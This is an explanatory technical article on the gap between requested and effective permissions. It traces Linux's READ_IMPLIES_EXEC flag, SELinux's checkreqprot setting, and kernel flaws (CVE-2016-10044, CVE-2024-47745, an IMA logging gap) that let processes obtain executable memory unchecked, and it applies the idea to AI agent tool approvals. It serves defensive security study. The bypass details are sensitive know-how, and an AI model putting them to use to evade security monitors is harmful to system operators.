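# Checking effective rather than requested permissions in operating systems and AI agent tools

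## Requested, granted and effective permissions

Operating systems use permissions to limit what each program may do, such as reading a file, opening a network connection or running the contents of a piece of memory as instructions. A program usually obtains a permission by requesting it, and on many systems a security component checks the request against a policy before the system acts on it. This check is useful only if the request describes what the program will receive. It often does, but a system may also apply defaults, implied rights and authority inherited from elsewhere, which give the program more than it requested. The same problem affects AI agents (language models connected to software that lets them edit files, run commands and call outside services), because users control them largely through settings and approval rules that describe requests.

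For example, a Linux program can call the kernel function mprotect to request any combination of read, write and execute access to part of its memory. Suppose an administrator has forbidden memory that is both writable and executable, and a program requests read and write access. A checker that inspects only the request will approve it because it doesn't include execute access. But if the process has the compatibility flag READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set, a request for read access will "implicitly add" execute access, according to the Linux manual's *mprotect(2)* page. The program then has memory it can both write to and execute, which the administrator had forbidden, even though nobody broke in and every component worked as documented.

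In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. For cases like the one above, that single word has to be split into three:

- The **requested permission** is what a program, agent or configuration file asks for.
- The **granted permission** is what the monitor approves, a monitor being any component that allows, refuses or records an action according to a policy.
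- The **effective permission** is what the program can actually do once the system has applied defaults, implied rights and inherited authority.

In the example, the program requested read and write, the monitor granted both, and the effective permissions were read, write and execute. The step that added execute is an implicit widening.

### A model of widening

Let r be the set of rights in a request and s the state of the system when the request arrives. The system turns the two into an effective permission e by some procedure T:

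e = T(r, s)

The state s covers everything outside the request that affects the result. For execute permission on Linux, the Linux manual lists the processor architecture, the kernel version and the state of the process. The compatibility flag is part of the process state. The manual's *personality(2)* page describes a set of such flags, which are separate for each process and change how certain kernel functions behave.

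A policy P takes a set of rights and returns either "allow" or "refuse". A monitor that applies P to the request misses a violation when

P(r) = allow and P(e) = refuse.

The administrator's policy in the example is commonly called W^X (read "write xor execute"). It allows memory to be writable or executable but not both, to stop an attacker who has written data into a program's memory from running that data as code. The policy allows r = {read, write} but forbids e = {read, write, execute}, so the monitor has missed a violation. If the program had requested only read access, the same flag would have produced {read, execute}, which W^X permits, so the harm depends on the combination of rights and not just on the added one. A monitor that inspects only r is safe only if T never adds a right that P restricts, meaning a right that would turn an allowed set into a forbidden one if added.

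The standard for Unix-like systems allows T to widen some memory protection requests, so widening is not always a bug. Under The Open Group's *mprotect* specification, an implementation may permit accesses other than those requested, within two limits. It may not let a write succeed unless the program requested write access, and it may not permit any access if the program requested none. For a policy that concerns only write access, checking r is sound on every conforming system, because T can never add that right. The standard gives no such assurance for policies that concern execute access.

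Sometimes the processor, rather than a flag, makes the effective permissions broader than the requested ones. The Linux manual notes that write access implies read access on i386 machines. According to the GNU C Library manual, execute access includes read access on most architectures, and read access includes execute access on some. A policy meant to stop a program from reading its own code would therefore fail on most architectures if the monitor checked only whether the program requested read access.

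### Narrowing and the umask

Systems also take rights away between the request and the result. The oldest everyday case on Unix is the umask, a set of permission bits that each process carries and that the kernel switches off whenever the process creates a file. Unix writes file permissions as three octal digits, for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else, and each digit adds up 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. In the usual case, according to the Linux manual's *umask(2)* page, a program creating a file requests 0666, which is read and write for everybody. The typical umask is 022, which removes write access from the group and from everyone else. The file ends up with 0644:

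0666 & ~022 = 0644

Under a policy against files that any user of the machine can modify, a monitor that inspects the request would refuse 0666, even though the resulting file would comply. This is a false alarm, with P(r) = refuse and P(e) = allow. Since 0666 is the usual request, the monitor would block most ordinary file creation, and users would notice within minutes.

Narrowing alone does not cause misses under an ordinary policy, where removing rights from an allowed set never makes it forbidden. If every right in e is also in r, and P allows r, then P allows e. The difference between false alarms and misses matters in practice because people can see a false alarm when it happens but get no sign of a miss. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related point about defaults. A faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people quickly detect, while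 one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The kernel ignores the umask in a directory that has a default access control list, a set of permissions that new files inherit. It instead applies the list and then switches off any bits that the request lacked. Suppose the list gives the group full access and everyone else read and execute. A request for 0666 then yields 0664, which lets the group write to the file. The kernel has still only narrowed the request. But a monitor that predicted the result from the request and a umask of 022 would have expected 0644 and missed a violation of any rule against group-writable files. Its model of T would be correct for most directories but would leave out the default list, which is part of s.

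### Two repairs

There are two general ways to close the gap. The first is to apply P to e. The simplest way to do this is to run the check after T, so that the monitor receives the final set of rights and has nothing to predict. If the check cannot be moved, the monitor can calculate T itself, with the risk that the umask example illustrates, or someone can read back the permissions in force after the system has carried out the request. Reading back avoids prediction, but by then the program has already held the rights for a moment.

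A success or error code is less reliable than reading back the permissions in effect. Under The Open Group specification, if a call to mprotect fails for any reason other than an invalid argument, the protection on some of the memory pages it covered may already have changed. A monitor that records a failed call as having changed nothing can therefore be wrong.

A process's umask is not always easy to inspect. Before version 4.7 of the Linux kernel, a process could learn its own umask only by setting a new one, because the function that returns the old value also replaces it. In a program with several threads, another thread might create a file under the temporary umask before the old one was restored. Since version 4.7, the kernel has also shown the umask in each process's status file, where it can be read without being changed.

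The second repair is to change s so that T cannot widen permissions, by clearing the compatibility flag, removing the permissive default or withdrawing the inherited credential. Checking r is then enough, and existing monitors need no change. However, this affects whatever relied on the old state. The flags described in the Linux manual emulate historical or architectural quirks, so clearing them may break the older programs for which kernel developers introduced them. The change must also persist, but a process can reset its own flags with the same function an administrator would use to clear them, and a child process inherits its parent's umask. Where the processor causes the widening, there may be no setting to change, which leaves only the first repair.

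### How this differs from a race

Implicit widening is easy to confuse with a better-known fault, the race between check and use ("time of check to time of use"). Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied the form in which a name comes to refer to a different object between one use of the name and the next. A privileged program might check that a file name refers to a file its user may modify, and then open the file by the same name. If an attacker makes the name point to the password file in the interval, the program opens the password file, even though the check was correct when the program made it.

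Widening can occur without any change between the check and the use. The same request in the same state produces the same excess rights every time, with no attacker and no particular timing. Repeating the check immediately before use does not help, because the second check examines the same incomplete request. Combining the check and the use into one uninterruptible step fixes a race, but it would not fix the flaw in the mprotect example.

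The two faults can occur together. A monitor that calculates e from the current state is exposed to a race if the state can change before the system carries out the request. The first repair therefore works best when the check runs inside the system, on the values it is about to use.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a component that checks everything a program tries to access goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with permission to program the machine. The study proposed a reference monitor that would check every reference a running program made to data, other programs or devices against the references authorized for its user. The monitor would also check that the reference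 was of the right kind, such as read, or read and write. Any implementation had to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

A checker like the one in the mprotect example could meet all three conditions and still fail. Nobody has tampered with it, the kernel calls it on every request, and its code may be only a few lines long. It fails because it compares the policy with the kind of access the program requested, not the kind it obtained. The processor does not catch the error either. It checks memory accesses against the effective rights, and the kernel sends an error signal to a process that violates them. Once the kernel has widened those rights, the processor enforces the widened version.

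Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement of constant invocation into the design principle of complete mediation, which says that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. They also advised scepticism towards designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update that result whenever authority changes. A standing approval is one such remembered result, and it can go out of date when what was approved gains new abilities.

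On Linux, the closest equivalent to Anderson's monitor is the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, which became part of the mainstream kernel in December 2003. Smalley, Fraser and Vance explain in *Linux Security Modules* that the framework adds no security by itself. It supplies hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where the kernel calls a separate security module, such as SELinux, for a decision. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, explain why the designers chose not to intercept programs' calls at the kernel's boundary, which would have required no change to the kernel. Checks at the boundary are open to races, may duplicate work the kernel already does, and may lack the context needed for a decision.

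The designers placed each hook just before the access, after the kernel has translated the program's names and numbers into its own internal objects. In their example of creating a directory, the kernel strips the requested mode down to the bits it recognises, then calls the hook with the reduced value before creating the directory. The designers rejected an existing, more general checking function as the only place for the hook because it lacked the name and mode of the new file. Most hooks can only restrict access. The kernel calls the module when it is about to allow something, and the module may refuse. A late hook makes it possible to check e but does not guarantee it, because the module can check only the values that the kernel passes to it.

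### Agents and their tools

A language model needs other software to open a file. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that specifies a function and its arguments, such as a file-reading function and a file path. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result. Approval rules determine which calls that software runs immediately, which need the user's approval and which it refuses. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network connections and system calls that a process can reach, regardless of how the request was worded. Many tools come from MCP servers, separate programs that offer functions to agents through a shared format, the Model Context Protocol. The server provides each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and runs the calls itself.

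In this model, r is the tool call, or the settings file that describes the sandbox. The state s includes the defaults that the surrounding software fills in, the folders and network routes that the sandbox leaves open, and the account the server runs under. A user who approves a tool named "read_file" has approved only the name, because what the call can reach depends on s and may grow if the server's operator later adds an argument to the tool.

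Applying P to e is harder for an agent than in a kernel. The effective permission on a page of memory is a few bits in a known place, and a hook can receive them. An agent's effective permission may be spread over a settings file, a sandbox, a server on another machine and an account with an outside service, each managed separately. Someone has to work it out from those parts or test it by attempting actions.

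## SELinux and memory made executable without a request

SELinux is a Linux security module that places each process in a domain and enforces a policy listing what each domain may do. For 18 years it had a setting that decided whether it checked the memory permissions a program requested or the ones the kernel was about to apply. The setting existed because of READ_IMPLIES_EXEC, the compatibility flag from the mprotect example, which adds execute access to a request for read access. By default SELinux checked the requested permissions until 2015 and the applied permissions after that. In 2023 the developers removed the choice.

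### Why the kernel adds execute permission

A processor finds the permissions for each page of memory in a page table. In *NX (No eXecute) support for x86* (2004), the kernel developer Ingo Molnar explained that these tables originally had no bit for execute permission on x86 processors. A program could map memory without requesting execute access, and the processor would still run code from it. This let attackers run code they had injected through buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data. AMD and later Intel added an NX ("no execute") bit, and Molnar wrote a patch that made Linux use it on x86.

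Some older programs depended on the missing bit because they ran code from memory for which they had never requested execute access. With the patch installed, the processor would stop them. In reply, Linus Torvalds (2004), who leads kernel development, asked how many old programs the patch broke. He also wanted a way to exempt a single process, such as an old version of Oracle or Flash.

To exempt old programs automatically, the kernel checked for PT_GNU_STACK, a header in the executable file that specifies whether the program needs an executable stack (the memory that holds the local data of each running function). Compilers and linkers older than the header leave it out. According to Cook (2020), in *x86/elf: Split READ_IMPLIES_EXEC from executable PT_GNU_STACK*, the workaround assumed that tools unable to state permissions for the stack might not state them correctly for other memory either.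 The kernel therefore made all readable memory executable if the header was missing.

Developers disagreed about how to treat programs whose header marked the stack as executable. In June 2004, Molnar proposed making only the stack executable and leaving the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, non-executable. Jakub Jelinek (2004), who had added the header, replied that he had always meant it to cover the stack, the heap and other mappings together. In his view, developers could use the executable marking for any program that expected readable memory to be executable.

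Linux 2.6.8 introduced the flag, according to the Linux man-pages. Molnar (2004), in *NX: clean up legacy binary support*, followed a suggestion from Torvalds and added the execute bit at the start of the kernel functions mmap, which creates a mapping, and mprotect, which changes an existing mapping's permissions. An earlier version had changed the default permissions of the whole process, which caused problems for memory that was supposed to allow no access. In Molnar's patch, the program loader set the flag only when the header was missing. By March 2005, the kernel also set it for programs whose header marked the stack as executable, which was closer to Jelinek's reading.

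A process keeps the flag when it starts another program, so a modern program launched from an old environment gets the old behaviour too. Molnar made the kernel clear the flag when it starts a setuid or setgid program, which runs with the rights of its owner or group rather than those of the user who starts it. Otherwise, a local attacker could set the flag beforehand and defeat the NX protection. SELinux also cleared the flag when a process changed domain by starting a new program. Neither measure covered a process that set the flag on itself after it had started.

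### From the request to the execmem check

Linux represents memory permissions as bits, with read as 1, write as 2 and execute as 4. A program that wants ordinary working memory requests read and write, or 1 + 2 = 3. The steps below follow the kernel's code after the changes in *Pass requested protection to security_file_mmap/mprotect hooks* (Smalley, 2005). Stephen Smalley worked on SELinux at the United States National Security Agency.

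1. The program calls mmap with the value 3. The kernel stores a copy of this value as reqprot, the requested protection. A filter at the system-call boundary would receive only this value.
2. The kernel tests whether the request includes read access and whether the process has READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set. If both are true, it adds the execute bit to prot, the protection it will apply. In binary, 011 combined with 100 gives 111, or 7.
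3. The kernel calls the LSM hook with both values, reqprot = 3 and prot = 7.
4. SELinux selects one of the two values and uses it to decide whether the mapping requires a permission named execmem.
5. If the mapping requires execmem and the policy does not give it to the process's domain, the call fails. Otherwise, if the remaining checks also pass, the kernel creates the mapping with the protection 7, whichever value SELinux checked.

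A W^X rule refuses a value if its write bit (2) and execute bit (4) are both set. The requested value, 3, does not have the execute bit set (3 & 4 = 0), so the rule allows it. The applied value, 7, has both bits set (7 & 2 = 2 and 7 & 4 = 4), so the rule refuses it.

SELinux's execmem check is stricter than W^X in one respect and looser in another. It applies to any executable memory that has no file behind it, even if the memory isn't writable. It also applies to a private mapping of a file (a copy whose changes do not reach the file on disk) if the mapping is both writable and executable. For a process with the flag set, the test in Smalley's patch gives these results:

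| Memory | Requested | Applied | execmem needed if SELinux checks the request | execmem needed if SELinux checks the applied value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file behind it | 3 | 7 | No | Yes |
| No file behind it | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Private file mapping | 3 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Private file mapping | 1 | 5 | No | No |
| Shared file mapping | 3 | 7 | No | No |

In the second row, W^X would allow the applied value of 5 (read and execute), but SELinux still requires execmem. In the last row, W^X would refuse the applied value, and execmem does not apply. For file mappings, SELinux also checks the process's permissions on the file.

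SELinux requires a second permission, execmod, when a process modifies a private file mapping and then uses mprotect to make it executable. Smalley and Brindle (2004) discussed both permissions on the SELinux mailing list when Smalley split a single check into the two. The usual legitimate cause is a text relocation, in which the loader adjusts addresses inside a library's code. Execmod applies to a process and a particular file, so an administrator can allow it for only the few libraries that need it. Here too, if the flag is set, a request for read access alone makes the modified mapping executable, and SELinux requires execmod only if it checks the protection applied rather than the protection requested.

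These checks are still needed when the processor has an NX bit. A contributor to a Red Hat mailing list explained that a mechanism like NX cannot distinguish a program's legitimate request for executable memory from the same request made by malicious code inside the program. SELinux adds a policy on which processes may make the request. SELinux also relies on NX, because without it the processor may still run code from the memory after SELinux refuses the request.

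### The argument for checking requests

In Linux 2.6.10, SELinux checked the memory permissions the kernel applied rather than those a program requested, and this could stop a machine from working. In January 2005 Greg Norris, who ran Debian on an old Pentium II server, reported many execmem refusals during start-up. The network did not come up and he couldn't log in at the console, although the same policy had worked under 2.6.9. The refused programs included uname, touch and sync, small utilities with no obvious reason to create executable memory. Smalley (2005), in *Re: lots of execmem failures with 2.6.10*, suspected that the programs lacked the PT_GNU_STACK header and that the kernel was adding execute permission to their requests.

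If he was right, the refusals also protected very little. A Pentium II has no NX bit, so it would run code from any readable memory, even if the kernel had marked that memory non-executable.

Norris offered to allow execmem in his policy, which would have got the machine running. But uname, touch and sync all ran in the domain that SELinux used for start-up scripts, so the change would have allowed execmem for every program in that domain, including modern ones that requested only what they needed. An attacker who took over one of those modern programs could then have explicitly requested executable memory.

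Smalley's patch of March 2005 addressed this problem and restored what SELinux had done before the kernel introduced the flag. Because of the flag, SELinux had been treating every read request from an old program as a request to read and execute. This, he wrote, "tends to distort policy even if it reflects what is ultimately possible." He was concerned that administrators would have to write execute permissions into their policies for programs that had never asked for them. He did not claim that the request described the program's access more accurately.

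Until then the hook had received only one value, which a source code comment described as the requested permissions even though the kernel had already widened it. Smalley passed both the requested and applied values to the hook, corrected the comment and added a switch named checkreqprot. SELinux checked the requested value when the switch was 1 and the applied value when it was 0. Distributions could set the default when they built the kernel, and administrators could change the setting at start-up or, if the policy allowed, while the system was running. The default was initially 1, which the help text recommended for anyone unsure.

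On 32-bit PowerPC, Smalley turned off the execmem and execmod checks. The architecture's standard program format required segments that were readable, writable and executable, so the checks would have refused ordinary programs under either setting.

In August 2005, the developer John Richard Moser asked whether an SELinux policy could reproduce the memory restrictions of PaX, a separate set of kernel protections. Smalley (2005), in *Re: SELinux policies, memory protections*, replied that the kernel added execute permission before calling SELinux. He described checkreqprot as a choice between the protection the application requested and the "effective protection" the kernel was applying.

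As long as only old programs had the flag, this was a reasonable compromise. An old program could have writable and executable memory without the policy's approval, but it would have had the same memory on an older processor, and SELinux still refused explicit requests from every other program in the domain. The weakness was easy to overlook because a skipped check leaves no refusal in the log. On a Fedora mailing list, a Fedora Core 5 user reported seeing no execmem complaints where someone testing the check might have expected them. It turned out that the policy allowed execmem by default and that checkreqprot was set to 1. Either setting was enough to hide memory that the flag had made executable.

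### The reversal

The compromise depended on programs not setting the flag themselves, but any process can set it. With his patch in July 2004, Molnar had published a version of a utility for manually turning the flag on for a program. He had considered an attacker who set the flag before starting a setuid program, and SELinux cleared the flag when a process changed domain. But with checkreqprot at 1, a program could still set the flag on itself, request read and write access, and receive executable memory even if its domain lacked execmem.

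In *I want to turn on a part of the kernel* (24 January 2014), Walsh forwarded to Fedora a request from the upstream developers that describes the consequence for SELinux's policy. The developer who wrote it explained that checkreqprot had originally spared administrators from adding execute permission throughout their policies for old programs. It also let anyone bypass the policy by building a program with the old marking. The developer had "later discovered" that a program could get the same result at any time by setting the flag itself.

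In the model e = T(r, s), the state s included a flag controlled by the program that SELinux was supposed to restrict, so clearing the flag could not be a lasting fix. Changing checkreqprot to 0 avoided the problem because SELinux would then check the resulting permissions, e, regardless of how the flag had been set.

The change arose from work on Android, whose developers were starting to apply execmem and related restrictions to native system daemons, the background services not written in Java. They made Android set checkreqprot to 0 at start-up, and Smalley then changed the Android policy so that only the kernel's domain could alter the setting. Otherwise, a privileged process might have switched SELinux back to checking requests.

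According to the Fedora request, the change should be safe there because Fedora already allowed execmem for most domains. That was probably true, but the widespread permission also limited the benefit, because SELinux's execmem decision is the same with either value for a domain that has the permission. The stricter setting mattered most for domains whose policy withheld it.

Fedora had made the change by September 2015, and Moore (2015), in *BUG: /selinux/checkreqprot should be set to 0 at boot*, asked for it in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to help prevent programs from bypassing SELinux's memory protections. The fix added a command to a start-up script, an approach another engineer called "really odd." In October 2016 the assigned engineer reverted it because of a related failure and closed the request without a fix.

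*selinux: change CONFIG_SECURITY_SELINUX_CHECKREQPROT_VALUE default* (Moore, 21 October 2015) edited two lines to change the upstream default from 1 to 0, starting with Linux 4.4. Kernels built with the default settings then checked the protection actually applied rather than the one requested, but only for calls that reached the hook, and some calls did not.

A new default has no effect on a distribution that sets the value itself. In April 2017 a user asked on Debian's mailing lists why its kernel still used 1, and Laurent Bigonville confirmed that CentOS 7.3 used 0. Ben Hutchings replied that the upstream default had only just changed, in a pre-release version of Linux 4.11, but someone corrected him, saying it had changed in October 2015, in Linux 4.4. Debian's developers adopted the new default soon afterwards, in a commit titled *selinux: Set SECURITY_SELINUX_CHECKREQPROT_VALUE=0, per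 default*. They warned that some old applications might break on systems with SELinux enabled, and explained how to restore the old behaviour at start-up.

### Fewer programs with the flag

Checking the applied value let SELinux detect the added permission, but the kernel still added it. A separate fix for that came in 2020. Cook argued that the kernel had been treating two kinds of program alike. A program that lacks the header was probably built with tools that did not account for executable permissions. A program that requests an executable stack may be modern, and may need only its stack to be executable so that it can run a small piece of code there. Making all of its readable memory executable also caused failures when it tried to map device memory that a driver did not allow to be executable.

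Cook's patch limited the effect of an executable-stack header to the stack. When Torvalds merged the patches for Linux 5.8, he noted that they also ended the automatic use of READ_IMPLIES_EXEC on 64-bit x86 and ARM systems. *Too Subtle to Notice* (Ye and Hu, 2025) reports, from the kernel's source code, that a program without the header still gets the flag on 32-bit systems. Every program gets it on ARM processors older than version 6, because those processors have no NX bit.

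Before this change, a developer could give a new program the flag without knowing it. If a developer adds a file of hand-written assembly code, even an empty one, and omits one line about the stack, the GNU tools may mark the whole program as needing an executable stack. Ye and Hu tested 21 tools that security researchers and companies had built to harden other programs, and 11 of them produced programs with executable stacks. Eight put the marking in the main program, so a kernel older than 5.8 would have made all of the program's readable memory executable. The other three put it in a shared library, which made the stack executable but did not set the flag.

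A developer working on CockroachDB, a commercial database, added an empty assembly file to make an optimisation work, and the change passed code review. It remained for four months, until another developer found that the program would not run under SELinux because the execmem rule refused memory that was both writable and executable. Nobody had intended to request such memory, so reading the source code for requests would have been a poor way to find the fault.

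The loader no longer sets the flag automatically, but a program can still set it, so the change to SELinux was still needed. With the loader fixed, SELinux refuses fewer ordinary programs when it checks the applied value, which weakens the compatibility argument of 2005.

### Removal, and what the file still accepts

In January 2020 Smalley proposed phasing out the old behaviour in *Documentation,selinux: deprecate setting checkreqprot to 1* (2020). The kernel would warn an administrator who set the switch to 1, but not one who set it to 0, and would still apply the setting. Android and some Linux distributions wrote a 0 to the file at every start-up for security and treated a failure to write it as a fatal error. Deleting the file would therefore have broken systems that had already adopted the safer setting.

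Moore agreed with the proposal, but in his reply to Smalley he delayed it by a full development cycle to give people time to complain. The deprecation appeared in Linux 5.7. In a later commit, *selinux: provide a "no sooner than" date for the checkreqprot removal*, Moore promised that the old behaviour would remain until at least June 2021.

The developers discussed the plan with several of the larger distributions that used SELinux, but they had no list of the smaller and home-made systems. They therefore made the old setting more annoying to use. When an administrator enabled it, the kernel logged a link to the deprecation notice and paused, and the developers lengthened the pause over time. Moore (2023) reports in *selinux: remove the 'checkreqprot' functionality* that nobody had objected by March 2023. He removed the code, and Linux 6.4 was the first release without it, according to the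 SELinux project's page *DEPRECATE runtime disable*.

The file and the start-up option still exist, but neither has any effect. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel accepts a 0 written to the file and discards it, which keeps old start-up scripts working. According to the deprecation notice, the kernel would reject a 1, but Moore's description of the final change mentions only a message in the kernel log. In either case, SELinux still checks the applied protection. An administrator who needs to run an old program must now grant the permission to the program's domain in the policy, which Smalley had tried to avoid in 2005.

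Nearly half of the 18 years passed before the Fedora request of 2014. During that time the setting seemed to weaken SELinux only for old programs, and changing it risked breaking them. Changing the upstream default then took 21 months, although the security argument was clear and the edit was tiny. The developers proposed deprecation four years later and removed the code three years after that. Much of that last delay was for people who might still depend on the old behaviour and whom the developers could not reach directly.

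The silence in 2023 suggests they could have moved sooner, though they could not have known that in advance. A related change in early 2025 caused the kind of failures they were trying to avoid. Version 2.41 of the GNU C Library stopped making a running program's stack executable when the program loaded a library that required it. Arch Linux users soon reported failures in software that included Discord, some Steam games and the Julia programming language. One of the distribution's contributors passed these on in a bug report at Sourceware (2025), the site that hosts the library's development.

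## Linux calls and logs that missed the added execute permission

Since 2015, SELinux has by default used its policy to check the memory permissions the kernel is about to apply. This works only if the kernel calls SELinux before it creates the memory. Developers found two system calls, one in 2016 and one in 2024, that created memory without calling the security hook, a failure of complete mediation. In 2023 they fixed a different fault that had caused the kernel's integrity log to receive the requested permissions instead of the applied ones for more than ten years. In all three cases, SELinux or the integrity log missed the execute permission that the kernel adds when a process has READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set.

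### Asynchronous I/O setup

The kernel holds a lock while it changes a process's memory mappings. Until 2012, the internal function that creates a mapping also called the security hook with the lock held, so any kernel code that used the function got the check. Viro's *take security_mmap_file() outside of ->mmap_sem* moved the call before the kernel takes the lock. Han (2024) later explained in *mm: move the check of READ_IMPLIES_EXEC out of do_mmap()* that a check inside the lock slows the kernel down and can cause deadlocks, in which two tasks each wait for a lock the other holds.

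After the move, an ordinary call to mmap went through these steps:

1. The kernel works out the final permissions and calls the hook with both the requested and the final values.
2. It takes the lock.
3. It calls the mapping function, known as do_mmap in recent versions, which works out the final permissions a second time and creates the mapping.

Kernel code that called the mapping function directly skipped step 1 but still got the extra execute permission, because the function added it in step 3.

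Asynchronous I/O (AIO) did this. It lets a program hand the kernel a batch of reads and writes and keep working while the kernel completes them. The program first calls io_setup, and the kernel creates a memory area, shared with the program, to track finished operations. A copy of the original vulnerability report at Exploit-DB, a public archive of such reports, shows that the AIO code requested only read and write access for this memory but called the mapping function directly. If the process had the compatibility flag set, the memory became both writable and executable, and SELinux could not refuse it.

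When a program calls io_setup, the kernel's own code chooses the memory permissions. It does not request execute access, which may be why the missing check looked harmless. In a later version of the proposal, Han points out that security modules restrict mappings of anonymous memory or of the kernel's private files only if the mapping is executable. None of the direct callers requested execute access, so skipping the check would have been safe if the mapping function had applied exactly the permissions requested. Because the function could add execute access, every caller had what Han calls an "implicit duty" either to run the check on the final permissions or to make sure the kernel could not widen them. Han adds that this duty was rarely noticed.

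*aio: mark AIO pseudo-fs noexec* (Horn, 2016) stopped Linux from adding execute permission to the AIO memory. That memory belongs to a file in a small file system that exists only inside the kernel. Linux does not add execute permission to a mapping if the file is on a file system marked "noexec", a setting that administrators normally use to stop people running programs from a disk. Horn's patch, which added six lines and removed one, marked the AIO file system the same way.

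The flaw is listed as CVE-2016-10044 in the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its record in February 2017 and lists the first fixed releases as Linux 4.7.7 and, in older series, 4.4.24 and 3.16.43. The flaw scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity.

An attacker could not use this flaw alone to break into a program. The original report describes SELinux's memory restrictions as making it "somewhat more difficult and much more annoying" to exploit memory corruption, and the AIO flaw removed that obstacle. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-10044* (2017) warns that the flaw could make other vulnerabilities easier to exploit. Red Hat rated the flaw medium in *CVE-2016-10044 kernel*, a bug report opened by Nemec (2017), and closed the report that May as "WONTFIX".

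### The same fault in remap_file_pages

Horn's fix covered only AIO's own memory. In 2024, Han reported and fixed the same bug in remap_file_pages, a system call that changes which pages of a file appear at which addresses in a shared mapping. Kernel developers had deprecated the call long before, and the kernel logs a warning when a program uses it.

According to Han, the original version of remap_file_pages did not change the memory's permissions. Developers later replaced it with an emulation that creates a new mapping to give old programs the same result. The emulation read the existing mapping's permissions and passed them to do_mmap as a new request. If the process had set READ_IMPLIES_EXEC in the meantime, do_mmap added execute access. Memory that SELinux had approved as readable and writable then became executable without a second check.

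NVD received the record for this flaw, CVE-2024-47745, in October 2024. Its description mentions the similarity to the AIO flaw. The first fixed releases include Linux 6.6.54, 6.10.13 and 6.11.2. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-47745* page lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 as affected but not version 7 or earlier, which fits Han's account that the newer implementation introduced the fault.

NVD and Red Hat scored the flaw very differently:

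| | NVD | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Effect on confidentiality | High | High |
| Effect on integrity | High | None |
| Effect on availability | High | None |

Red Hat gives two reasons for its lower rating. The attack requires a process to set the compatibility flag and then call remap_file_pages on writable memory, which many workloads never do. A successful bypass also doesn't necessarily give the attacker full control of the machine, because the benefit depends on what code or memory the attacker can manipulate.

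How often ordinary programs make these calls is a poor guide to the danger, since an attacker who can already make system calls from inside a process can make both deliberately. Red Hat's point about the limited benefit is stronger. As with AIO, the attacker needs another flaw first, and NVD assumes in its score that the attack ends in a complete compromise. But Red Hat's rating of a high effect on confidentiality and none on integrity is hard to explain, because if an attacker can use the flaw to run injected code, that code can alter data as well as read it. For an administrator, the flaw matters most on machines that rely on SELinux to contain programs that attackers may take over.

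### The follow-up to the first fix

Han's first fix, which Moore committed, closed the bypass by adding the missing call to the security hook just before remap_file_pages creates the new mapping. However, remap_file_pages already held the memory lock at that point, while the other callers run the check before taking the lock.

The new call created a possible deadlock with IMA, the kernel's integrity log, which runs as part of the same check and needs a lock on the file it is examining. *mm: Split critical region in remap_file_pages() and invoke LSMs in between* (Shutemov, 2024) describes how remap_file_pages and IMA now took the memory lock and the file lock in opposite orders. Two tasks could therefore each hold one lock and wait for the other. Syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel with unusual sequences of calls, reported the problem.

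In Shutemov's fix, the kernel first takes the memory lock for reading, finds the mapping, notes its file and flags, and works out the permissions to request. It then releases the lock and runs the security check. Finally, it takes the lock again for writing and confirms that the mapping still has the same file and flags before going ahead. If either has changed, the call fails.

The comparison at the end is necessary because the repair for this implicit widening introduces a race. Another thread could replace the mapping between the check and the use, and the kernel would then act on memory that the security module had not examined.

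The follow-up reached the main kernel in 6.12-rc6, a test release of Linux 6.12. Developers of the Linux distribution openEuler tracked their copy of Shutemov's patch under the original CVE number. Someone who checked only for the first fix could therefore think a kernel was fully repaired when it still had the locking problem.

### The integrity log

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records which files a machine has used. When a program opens or maps a file that IMA's policy covers, IMA measures the file by calculating a hash, a short value that changes if the file's contents change, and adding it to a list. With the MMAP_CHECK policy rule, IMA measures files that programs map into memory as executable. With another type of rule, IMA can block the mapping of a file that fails an integrity check.

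IMA originally received the permissions the kernel was about to apply. The function that called both SELinux and IMA stored the requested permissions in a single variable, added execute access if necessary, and passed the result to both.

*take calculation of final prot in security_mmap_file() into a helper* (Viro, 2012) moved this calculation into a separate function, which returned the final permissions and left the original variable unchanged. SELinux received the returned value, but IMA still received the original variable, which now held only the requested permissions. Viro wrote the change (commit 98de59bfe4b2f) on 30 May 2012, in the same series that moved the hook out of the lock, and committed it on 1 June.

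A comment above IMA's function still described the value as the protection the kernel would apply, the reverse of the error in the comment Smalley had corrected in 2005.

After Viro's change, a program with the compatibility flag set could request read access when mapping a file, receive executable memory, and leave no entry in IMA's list. *ima: Align ima_file_mmap() parameters with mmap_file LSM hook* (Sassu, 2023) gives the example of a program that sets the flag on itself. The kernel also set the flag automatically for many old programs, so the list could have had gaps even on machines where nobody was trying to evade it.

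Roberto Sassu proposed a one-line fix in December 2022. Moore thought it was reasonable but worried about its impact, because the change that had caused the fault was about ten years old. Sassu replied in *security: Restore passing final prot to ima_file_mmap()* (2023) that a user would want to know that a system was not measuring what it was supposed to. He also wrote a small program that set the flag and mapped a test file for reading. Without the patch, the file did not appear in IMA's list.

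Kees Cook had noticed the mismatch too. In his draft code for turning IMA into an ordinary security module, IMA received both values and tested the requested one, which would have made the faulty behaviour look deliberate. Sassu checked the code's history and found that the developers had originally meant IMA to use the applied value.

### Remote servers and the option to keep the fault

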